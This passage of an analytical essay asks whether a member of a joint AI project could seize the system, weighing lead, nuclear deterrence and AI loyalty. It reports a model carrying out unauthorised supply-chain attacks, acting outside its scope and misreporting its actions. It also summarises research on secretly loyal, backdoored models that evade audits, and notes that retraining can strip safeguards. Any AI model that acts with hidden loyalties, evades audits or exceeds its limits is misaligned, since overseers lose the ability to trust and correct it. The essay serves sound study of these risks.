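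This all assumes that the rivals stay behind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why they might not. The first is theft. They mention a five-level security scale on which a developer at the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take much longer than a few months. The second reason is imitation. A developer can recover some of the abilities of a rival's model by querying it through its public interface and training on the answers, without access to the weights.

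If rivals stole the weights after one month and could run them as well as the holder, the holder would have no lead, however fast it was progressing, because even a tenfold speedup would multiply a lag of zero. The same is true if the other eight founders already had a copy.

A joint project may have better security than today's companies, and Forethought's plan calls for very strong protection. But a seizer would have to defend the system against former partners who had helped build it, would know the software, and might have sympathisers among the remaining staff.

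### Does AI research compound?

The tenfold speed-up was only an assumption, and the lead depends heavily on it. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists in all, have made one of the most careful attempts to find out whether AI progress could feed on itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. This happens when

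(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They estimate that the first number is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Ideas get harder to find, so effort has had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. The third number is about 6.5 if capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index.

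For AI to supply the extra research effort by itself, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since AI coding agents arrived. Over 4.5 points, that multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but effort would need to double. The product of the three numbers is about 0.6, so the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, although the 9% seems to be rising.

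This test applies unusually well to a seizer. A leading company with good relations abroad can keep adding chips and researchers, so its progress may accelerate even if feedback from AI is too weak to cause that alone. A seizer cut off from foreign chips and staff would be much closer to the economists' case, in which outside inputs are held fixed. If the product stayed at 0.6, the seizer's research would gradually slow. It could get a one-time, temporary boost by moving all the chips that had been serving customers into research.

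However, the estimate is too uncertain to be reassuring. The same paper lists another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, each point would need to make research only about 7% more productive, so the present 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, each unit of effort produces less progress, and the requirement is higher than 15%.

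In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call the calibration a very loose first draft. They discuss several bottlenecks that might cause an acceleration to fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Reports from inside AI companies suggest that AI is making research faster, but it is hard to tell by how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of the productivity gain. Technical workers in one survey put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported a gain of roughly four times in its documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and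 people often misjudge their own productivity.

Computing power for experiments is probably the most serious bottleneck for a seizer. One estimate in the paper is that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If clever researchers can't make up for a lack of experiments, half the data centres might support little more than half the research, even with unlimited AI researchers.

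AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model depends on two procedures that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient would cut the total from 100 units to 55, and eliminating its use of computing power would still leave 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up and then stalls on whatever AI cannot improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Several prominent researchers have observed that such agents now contribute to frontier research on their own, but make only the easier advances, which are the low-hanging fruit in this comparison.

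Even if AI research did compound, the resulting AI might become superb at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming, optimisation and parts of mathematics, without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. A seizer could have the tenfold speed-up and still have a system not much better than a rival's at running a factory or planning a war.

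Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, and an owner without control does not dominate anybody. In the seizer's calculation, this risk belongs under loyalty (L), because letting it lower d as well would count it twice.

### Turning software into arms

The holder of a seized system would have to turn a lead in software into power over other countries, and much of that work is physical. New weapons may require experiments that nobody can speed up, large amounts of energy, and armed forces that know how to use them. As pimpale notes, a new weapon may also fail outside the laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The history of these technologies suggests that military advantage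 comes slowly, as a country spreads the technology through its economy and builds large numbers of useful weapons. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which makes a surge in production less likely.

In the earlier example, suppose the holder needs 24 months to build the factories for a new kind of drone, however good its designs are. Its rivals reach its starting point after four months. If the older designs are good enough, they can begin building then and finish four months after the holder, even though the holder has a 40-month lead in software.

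The best reply is that a superintelligent AI would not be limited to the pace of human construction. MacAskill and Hadshar think the leading project might even outmanoeuvre other governments without using force. Some weapons, such as cyberweapons, hardly need factories and mainly take computers, which the seizer already has. The longer physical construction takes, the more a seizer would have to rely on hacking, persuasion and sabotage, and the less its dominance would look like a conventional military victory.

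Other countries would also respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing towards superintelligence faces a dilemma. Its rivals will keep pace if they can steal its work, and if they can't, they may attack before the project is finished, even at some risk of nuclear escalation, because they expect to be powerless against it afterwards. Building a lead gradually would not help the state much either, since rivals could see the result coming and intervene long before then.

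A shared project weakens this argument. The other members would have had no reason to attack the system while it was growing, because they owned part of it, and they would have stopped building alternatives. A member that seized the system could therefore start from a stronger position than rivals would have let anyone reach by racing openly, with data centres full of chips that the other members had helped to pay for.

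On the other hand, a seizure would be hard to miss. The other founders would notice that they had lost access, and they would know where the data centres were. Whether they could respond in time depends on what pimpale calls the breakout time, or how long the holder needs control of the AI before its advantage becomes decisive. Even a brilliant long-term plan is of little use if it takes two years and the seizer's former partners can disable its data centres in two weeks, but they may be too late if the seizer needs only a few days.

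### The problem of nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle to complete dominance. Of the eight other founders in Forethought's plan, only the UK has them, but so do Russia and China, which are not founders. Katzke and Futerman point out that the US might be unwilling to lose one major American city even if it would win an all-out war with China. An AI that made victory more certain would do little to change that unless it could also protect the city.

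For retaliation to deter an attack, the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order it, enough of their weapons must survive, and the attacker must care about the kind of damage they would do. pimpale argues that an advantage is decisive only if it removes at least one of these conditions. A sudden strike might kill the leaders, a better way to find submarines and missile launchers might let the attacker destroy the weapons, and missile defences or shelters might limit the damage.

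A high chance of sinking each submarine can still leave the holder with an unacceptable risk, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Suppose the holder has to sink ten, with an independent 95% chance of sinking each one. It will sink all ten only about 60% of the time. If the chance for each is 99%, that rises to about 90%.

Someone who believes a seized system would give its holder dominance can reasonably object that the chances would not be independent. If an AI found a way to make the ocean transparent, the method would probably reveal every submarine at once. The holder would then face one risk, that the method didn't work, instead of ten separate ones. But the holder would have to be very sure that it worked, and rivals would have strong reason to look for a countermeasure.

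To gain dominance, the holder must also be willing to use what the system makes possible. pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity. A terrorist group might use it, but a democracy would not, so it could not give a democracy a decisive advantage. An elected government might also refuse to launch a surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces, even if the attack would kill fewer people.

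These obstacles suggest that a d of 0.7 is rather high. Suppose dominance requires the seizer to gain a large enough lead, turn it into usable power before the others stop it, and remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the seizer gave each step an 80% chance, given success in the earlier ones, d would be about 0.51. A d of 0.7 would require a chance of about 89% at each step. In the running example, seizure is a good bet only if d exceeds 0.83, which would require about 94% at each step.

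This calculation holds only if all three steps are necessary. A seizer content with subnuclear dominance could skip the last. A large enough lead would also make the later steps much easier, so someone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion could give each step a probability close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their arguments inconclusive. They think dominance is less likely than people who favour racing tend to assume, but they would lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly.

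### Could a seizer measure its advantage beforehand?

A member of the project could measure some of this before deciding whether to seize the AI. It would be well placed to learn whether AI research compounds. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, but the project's managers would have those figures in their accounts. They could also give some teams a stronger model than others and compare the teams' progress. A member with submarines could test whether the AI could find them.

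Measurements of a system's general ability are less useful than they look. In tests of AI research, for example, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues find such results hard to place on a common scale, and point out that benchmark questions differ from the real problems of training a model. Performance also depends on the software around a model, so a seizer that took only the weights might end up with a weaker system than the one it had tested.

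Another common measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI can complete half of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Cunningham and colleagues note that this measure and the Epoch Capabilities Index both have flaws. If specialists lack a fully reliable measure of how well an AI does ordinary technical tasks, a government will find it even harder to measure an AI's ability to win a war.

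Better tests would only partly solve this problem, because a benchmark measures a system against a fixed set of tasks, while dominance depends on how the holder compares with rivals who can respond. A perfect score would not show whether another country has an AI that would score just as well, how quickly the holder could build drones, or whether an enemy had found a new way to hide its submarines.

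The seizer would also need to know how far behind its rivals were, and rivals have good reasons to hide this. A mistake could be serious because a speed-up multiplies it. In the earlier example, a four-month lag and a tenfold speed-up gave a lead of 40 months. If a rival had been training in secret and was only one month behind, the lead would be ten months. If all the members of a project have promised not to train frontier models, any member that breaks the promise will be especially careful to hide it.

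Some of the most useful capabilities would be impossible to test realistically before an attack. pimpale separates public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they learned of them. A government can test a new missile openly and then threaten to use it, but a realistic test of a hidden weakness in another country's nuclear command system might reveal the weakness and lead that country to repair it.

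## Would the AI obey whoever seized it?

In the running example, the seizer put the chance that the AI would be loyal, L, at 0.6. That estimate accounts for four ways the AI might fail to obey.

If the project trained the AI to serve its members jointly, the AI might keep to its charter and refuse to work for a member that broke the rules by seizing it. Its makers would regard that refusal as a success.

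Long before the seizure, another member's engineers, a foreign intelligence service or one of the project's own managers could have trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them.

The AI might be misaligned and use the seizure for its own ends. It could help the seizer as long as this brought it more computers, more weapons or less supervision, and then stop.

Finally, hurried retraining might damage the AI. A seizer that expected the AI to refuse its orders would probably try to retrain it to change its allegiance, under time pressure and without the help of many of the people who built it. The retrained AI might behave unpredictably in a war even if it had behaved well in a few tests.

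### Which failures does a seizure cause?

Members face some of these dangers even if nobody seizes the system, and a danger that is the same either way doesn't affect the decision whether to seize it. So a would-be seizer has to consider what causes each failure as well as how likely it is.

| How loyalty fails | Does the seizure cause it? |
|---|---|
| The AI keeps to its charter and refuses | Yes. A member that follows the rules never meets this refusal |
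| The AI secretly serves someone else | Partly. The allegiance is already there, but a seizure may activate it |
| The AI is misaligned | Partly. The aims are already there, but a seizure may give the AI its chance to act on them |
| Hurried retraining damages the AI | Yes. Without a seizure, nobody needs to rush |

How much a hidden allegiance would deter seizure depends on whether it would also harm members that stayed in the project. If one member's engineers had secretly trained the AI to sabotage anyone who seized it, members that kept to the rules would be unaffected, so the whole danger would count against a seizure. If the engineers had instead trained the AI to favour their own country in everything, the other members would lose by staying in the project too. One of them might consider a seizure to escape that influence, although it would then be holding the same compromised AI.

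The more a seizer already doubts that the system would bring dominance, the less doubt about its loyalty is needed to deter the seizure. With d, the chance of dominance, at 0.7 and S at 0.5, a seizure is a bad bet if the failures it causes have a combined probability of at least 29%. If d is only 0.51, as it was for three steps at 80% each, about 2% is enough.

### AI in place of soldiers and officials

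The fullest case that AI would make it easier to seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It is mainly about a small group taking over a country, but much of its reasoning also applies to a shared system. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. If AI can do all of these jobs, a plotter no longer needs these people's consent.

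Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of their scenarios, a military rushing to deploy robots trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then receive some illegal orders and carry them out.

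The second factor is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve an institution while covertly working for someone else, as a human spy does. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

Each factor makes the others easier to bring about. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obeyed him could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to its successors, until one was running military equipment. A head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether the systems already there would support a coup.

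A plotter may not need to control the whole army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson says that military coups succeed largely by convincing soldiers, who don't want to be on the losing side, that the coup has already succeeded. A small force that takes the radio station and the main government buildings can therefore be enough. He thinks a coup could work if 10% of military AI systems secretly served the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

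If Davidson and his co-authors are right, AI would remove one of the oldest reasons plotters have to hold back. It would also weaken Bostrom's point about conspirators fearing one another, because someone with an AI workforce needs fewer accomplices.

But a plotter who relies on AI instead of people replaces many separate doubts with one. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 60% chance of obeying the plotter. It is almost certain that more than 500 will obey, which may be enough. If the plotter instead has 1,000 copies of one model that all behave the same way, and the model has a 60% chance of obeying, there is a 40% chance that none of the copies will obey.

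Soldiers and copies of a model differ less than this suggests, because soldiers watch one another and tend to change sides together, and copies do not always act alike. Still, a hidden flaw in the weights would be in every copy. A plotter can also use long experience with people to learn something about soldiers, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI.

Davidson adds that a general-purpose model would probably not control every drone and robot itself. Instead, it would help design hundreds of specialised AI systems that would interact in complicated ways, and military contractors would check the designs for flaws. He thinks it might be very hard to secretly make all these systems obey a small group. A member that had openly seized the shared system would not need secrecy, but it would still have to make the many specialised systems obey it, and they might not do so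 even if the original model did.

### Why a coup leader must trust the AI

One of the best arguments for deterrence comes from Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research and a co-author of the same report. When an online discussion after its publication turned to whether a human coup would make a later AI takeover less likely, Finnveden replied that someone who attempted an AI-enabled coup would probably also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

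He reasoned that a coup leader who uses an AI to seize power has to trust it. Normally, a cautious developer would have many people monitor such an AI, test it and stop it if necessary. The coup leader can't easily do this because most people oppose the coup, and anyone able to check the AI could also expose or obstruct the plan. So human supervision is weakest just when the AI gains control of weapons and institutions.

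This matters for the cancellation problem because a seizure could greatly increase the danger from a misaligned AI by removing the people who might have contained it. In the earlier example, the common danger was 25%, and the member would hold back only if a seizure raised it to about 33%. Losing most of the human overseers could plausibly raise it that much, though nobody has measured the effect.

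The argument applies more strongly to a faction than to a state. A few managers who took the project for themselves would have to hide from nearly everyone. But if the US government took the system from its foreign partners, many American engineers, officers and officials might support it and could keep supervising the AI. Although they would know less about it than the full staff did, and some would resign in protest, the government would still have people to turn to, unlike Finnveden's coup leader, who would have almost no one. AI's ability to replace reluctant soldiers would also matter less to a government whose soldiers were willing.

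Finnveden also thought that if AI systems took over a country and then handed power to the coup leader, alignment had probably been going well. An objector replied that misaligned AI might benefit from working through people for some time after the coup, and Finnveden partly conceded the point. He described a case in which the AI systems are almost certain to take control eventually, but keep a human leader who believes he is in charge because this is convenient for international politics.

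The AI's obedience in the first weeks would therefore be little evidence of its loyalty, because a misaligned AI that was waiting for more factories, weapons or computers would obey too. By the time the seizer could tell whether the AI was loyal, it would probably be too late to go back to sharing.

### Would the seizer see the danger?

Misalignment deters only someone who suspects it. Davidson tells Filan that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. But a president who wrongly believed it was aligned, he says, might do so and stage a coup, making it easier for the AI to take over later. Forethought likewise says in its report that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed until the AI took power itself.

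Doubt about the AI's loyalty could fail to deter a plotter when deterrence is most needed. If a developer sees clear signs of misalignment, a plotter will probably see them too. But a system that hides its aims well enough to pass the developer's tests will also reassure the plotter.

Filan suggests that a plotter should worry about an AI's loyalty even without clear signs of disloyalty. If the head of an AI company trained a model to be secretly loyal to him, he would know that a model could pass everyone's tests while hiding its real allegiance. He should therefore worry that it was hiding a different allegiance from him.

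Davidson is not convinced, because in his view the ability to deceive does not show that the AI has aims of its own. The company might also have trained the AI to fool outside auditors, whose methods the company knew, while keeping for itself more sophisticated tests that the AI had never learned to pass. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can deceive their developers unaided, because training an AI to deceive through a large, well-informed effort is much easier than the AI working out a deception alone.

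Filan then supposes that the head of the company is 95% confident in the AI. A one in 20 chance of bringing about a catastrophe is quite bad for someone who already has a comfortable life. Whether it is bad enough to deter a seizure depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than an ordinary failure. For a seizer with S at 0.5 who is certain of dominance, the gamble is worth 0.95 if failure scores 0, which is well above S. If the catastrophe scores −10, making it ten times as bad as success is good, the gamble is worth 0.45, which is below S, and the seizer should hold back.

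That result holds only if the one in 20 risk comes from the seizure. Davidson points out that the company may already have accepted a 5% risk of misalignment, or a 0.5% risk, when it decided to deploy the model. The relevant question is then how much risk a secret loyalty would add. Filan replies that the plotter must also spread the AI faster and give it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson agrees that this is a good point, but he expects companies to deploy their AI very widely anyway, in which case a coup could add little risk.

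A shared project might be more cautious than those companies. If its members kept the AI away from weapons and limited what it could do without approval, a seizer would have to remove these limits to gain anything, and would then be taking a risk that the other members had deliberately avoided.

### Better alignment also helps a usurper

Better alignment is the best way to reduce the danger from misaligned AI, but some critics think it creates another danger. When researchers call an AI "safe", they often mean that people can control it, and the critics ask which people. A technique that makes an AI reliably follow instructions works for anyone who can give them, including a repressive government or someone who has just stolen the weights.

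They also argue that dictators have historically had to work with subordinates who disobeyed, hid bad news, or failed to coordinate. An aligned AI could remove these limits on tyranny by giving a ruler reliable servants, much better information and close coordination. More controllable AI is also easier to sell, which attracts investment and may bring dangerous systems sooner. On this view, alignment researchers should consider keeping some of their techniques private.

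An AI that nobody can control is hardly better than one that obeys whoever seized it. If alignment fails, the AI can still concentrate power, but it will hold that power itself. Alignment research also covers many kinds of work. A method for finding an AI's hidden aims helps people discover a plot, while a method for making an AI follow any order is more useful to the plotter. Critics of alignment research may be right about methods for obedience without having a good case against methods for finding hidden aims.

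In the earlier model, progress in controlling AI could weaken deterrence. The model used m for the chance that the AI escapes the control of whoever is in charge, and k for the chance that it obeys the seizer if it doesn't escape. Suppose better techniques reduce m from 0.25 to 0.05 and, by making the AI easier to steer, raise k from 0.6 to 0.8. With d at 0.7, d × k rises from 0.42 to 0.56, and seizing the AI becomes worth the risk. The fall in m makes everyone safer, but it doesn't affect the decision to seize the AI because m cancels out of the calculation.

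Progress could also lower k while making the AI safer for all the members, if better techniques let the project build an AI that kept firmly to its charter. The outcome depends on whom the AI obeys and how hard that is to change afterwards. The seizer has an advantage because it would be the last to train the AI, and those who hold a model's weights can often remove its safeguards by retraining it.

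Retraining may also be unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that employees of AI companies have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. If a shared project kept such a model for its own research, a seizer could take it instead. The charter-keeping model's refusal would then not deter anyone who knew about the helpful-only one.

It is less clear how much damage hurried retraining would do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites research in *Nature* which found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. This gives a seizer good reason to worry about side effects. However, the finding concerns particular tasks and today's models, and it doesn't show that trying to change a model's allegiance would usually go wrong. Recent experiments with secret loyalties suggest that a model's allegiance can sometimes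 change with little effect on the rest of its behaviour.

### How well can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

In one of these experiments, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, to favour a particular politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

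The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations where it was supposed to. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary requests, the models' answers stayed very close to the original models' answers.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with "black-box" methods, which use only what a model writes, not its internal workings. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 responses for each model and technique at each of several levels of knowledge.

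| What the auditor knew | Share of responses that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician whom the model favours | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each zero comes from only 30 responses, and all five techniques together gave 150 responses per model at each level. If each response had an independent one in 50 chance of exposing the loyalty, auditors would still have missed it in all 150 about 5% of the time. So the true rate may be slightly above zero, and someone with a great deal of computing power could ask many more questions.

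A seizer might also have a shorter list of suspects than an ordinary auditor. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of possible beneficiaries and activating conditions. If the seizer suspected the other eight founders and could think of 100 conditions, 20 conversations for each combination would come to 16,000, which anyone with a large data centre could easily run. If it also suspected company executives, officials and foreign agents, the list might grow to 1,000 names and the number of conversations to two million. The seizer would still miss any condition it hadn't thought of.

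Even a correct guess may not give a clear answer. When Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor both the politician and the activating conditions, the three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal. Some models will go along with an extreme request no matter who benefits, so an auditor has to compare the suspect model with a clean one, which a seizer might not have.

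Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and asked another AI to rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100. When one in eight conversations was harmful, five of the seven with the highest rating came from the harmful set. When only one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating did. These numbers are very small, but a single suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation.

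A member of the project might be able to inspect the AI's training data before a seizure, which would be a big advantage over testing only the finished model. But whoever planted a secret loyalty would have good reason to delete the evidence. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might write training data that looks harmless.

Retraining the AI might not make it obey either. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who found that hidden behaviours can survive safety training, and that training against them can teach a model to hide them better. A seizer could therefore retrain the AI until it obeyed in every test, and it could still keep its old loyalty.

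For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others included flattering the user and inventing citations. The researchers also trained every model not to confess to its hidden behaviour.

They then gave an AI investigator various tools and asked it to find the behaviour. It had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% using the best tool, which had another AI write many different passages for the model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

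A seizer holds the weights, so it can also inspect the model's internals, which most outside auditors cannot do. In these tests, tools for inspecting internals sometimes helped, but they did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up useful evidence that the investigator didn't understand, or could distract the investigator from something that ordinary questions would have revealed. Lamerton and Roger are more hopeful about inspecting internals, because earlier research detected some hidden behaviours using simple measurements of a model's internal activity.

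Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

None of these results applies directly to a superintelligent AI. Researchers deliberately added the behaviours, which may make them easier to find than aims that emerge during ordinary training. A better investigator would probably find more than the fairly small model used in AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, but a more capable target might also hide more. For now, a prudent seizer could not treat a clean audit as proof that the AI had no hidden aims.

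### GPT-6.1 Astra

Evidence about obedience also comes from a model that nobody deliberately made disloyal. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes performed tasks it wasn't authorized to perform, without checking with anyone, and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

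Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* does not identify them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an AI within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. All three accounts rely on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, and none gives OpenAI's underlying test results.

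Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that others relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was out of bounds. Sometimes it noted that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless.

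These models accepted their user's goal but pursued it too hard, which some seizers might find useful. A model that ignores limits to finish a task could be more willing to break a charter than one that follows instructions carefully.

An AI that ignored limits on its orders would also be dangerous in a confrontation with nuclear powers. A seizer might order it to disable a rival's data centre without touching the rival's military networks, because an attack on those networks could look like the start of a nuclear strike. If the AI treated that restriction as an obstacle, it could start a war that the seizer had tried to avoid. A loyal AI would therefore have to respect the seizer's limits as well as be willing to help.

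The two Astra models also give some support to Katzke and Futerman's view that capability and loss of control may rise together. OpenAI's newer model was better at its work but worse at staying within bounds. This is one case, and developers may learn to correct the problem. But OpenAI, which had full access to the model and its makers, decided not to release it and set out to investigate what had gone wrong. A seizer whose rivals were trying to catch up would find it harder to put off using the AI.

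### Could a seizer audit the AI in time?

Even a mediocre audit can affect the decision. Suppose the seizer gives the AI a 60% chance of being loyal, and its audit never mistakes a loyal AI for a disloyal one. If the audit catches 58% of disloyal systems, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result raises L from 0.6 to about 0.78. With d at 0.7, the gamble is then worth 0.55, and the seizure becomes a good bet.

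| Share of disloyal systems that the audit catches | L after a clean result | Value of the gamble if d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 22% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 58% | 0.78 | 0.55 |

In this example, an audit that caught a little over 40% of disloyal systems would remove the deterrent if it found no sign of disloyalty. If the best of these audits found none, the AI would still be disloyal about one time in five, but the seizer would accept that risk.

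The numbers are illustrative, because AuditBench measured how often an investigator identified a known behaviour in models that all had one. A real audit would also raise false alarms, and it might be much worse at finding the kind of disloyalty the seizer most feared. If it detected none of the dangerous cases, as in most of Lamerton and Roger's tests, a clean result would give the seizer no evidence about the AI's loyalty.

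An audit after the seizure would also take time. With L at 0.78, the seizer would need d to stay above 0.64. If rivals caught up during several months of tests and d fell to 0.6, the gamble would be worth only 0.47. In the first days, when the other founders might be preparing to disable the data centres, the seizer would have to rely on the AI before the audit was finished or do without it.

The seizer would do better to audit the AI beforehand. A member of the project could take part in ordinary safety testing, read the reports and perhaps inspect the training data without arousing suspicion. These checks help find misalignment and hidden loyalties, but they would be much less useful for finding out whether the AI would obey after a seizure. Testing that directly would involve describing the seizure to the AI. Other members might see the test in the project's records, and the seizer would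 have trouble explaining it plausibly.

The AI might also recognise that it is being tested. Eastern Eye reports that the AI Security Institute thought awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. A model might attack because it thinks no real person will suffer, or behave well because it thinks someone is watching. After many mock seizures, a seizer might still not know how the AI would act in a real one, when its actions had consequences and there was no longer a joint project to correct it.

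Retraining also makes the earlier audits out of date. A member that had spent two years learning how the charter-keeping AI behaved would know less about the version it had altered the day after the seizure. It would have to test that version separately, with fewer experts and less time. A seizer could avoid this if a suitable version already existed within the project, which is another reason a helpful-only model would be so valuable to it.

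### Could it trust the AI's own assurance?

The seizer could ask the AI whether it would obey. An AI that kept to its charter might say that it would not work for a member that had broken the rules, and the seizer would have little reason to think it was bluffing.

An AI's promise to obey would be much weaker evidence. A loyal AI would make it, but so would a misaligned AI that wanted to be seized, or one that secretly served somebody else. If all three would make the same promise, hearing it should not change the seizer's estimate of the AI's loyalty.

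The experiments give little reason to rely on what a model says about itself. When Lamerton and Roger questioned their loyal models directly without naming the politician, none of the responses revealed the loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues' models often confessed at first, but much less often after being trained not to. A seizer could not trust every confession either, because when the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to kinds of misalignment they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

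A seizer with exclusive access to the AI might ask it to check other systems, such as the ones controlling drones. This helps only if the AI is loyal to the seizer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a secretly loyal AI could give misleading technical and strategic advice to its principal's opponents. A seizer could be one of those opponents without knowing it. Asking other copies of the same model would not help much, because a loyalty hidden in the weights would be in all of them. An independently built AI would be a better check, but if the members had kept their promise not to train frontier models elsewhere, the best one available would probably be old and much weaker than the system it had to judge.

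## Has doubt about a weapon held anyone back before?

No state has had the chance to seize a shared AI system, so the closest evidence probably comes from nuclear weapons. One country had them alone for four years, another inherited warheads it could not launch, and in 1946 American officials designed a system of jointly owned atomic plants that explicitly accounted for the risk of seizure.

Cases where people doubted a weapon and held back are easy to find. To show that the doubt caused the restraint, we would need to know that the decision-makers were aware of the doubt and would have gone ahead without it.

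### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Bostrom treats this monopoly as an example of a great advantage left unused, but the US had very few bombs for most of that period. The Department of Energy (1993) published the size of the stockpile decades later.

| Year | Bombs in the US stockpile | Total yield in megatons |
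|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

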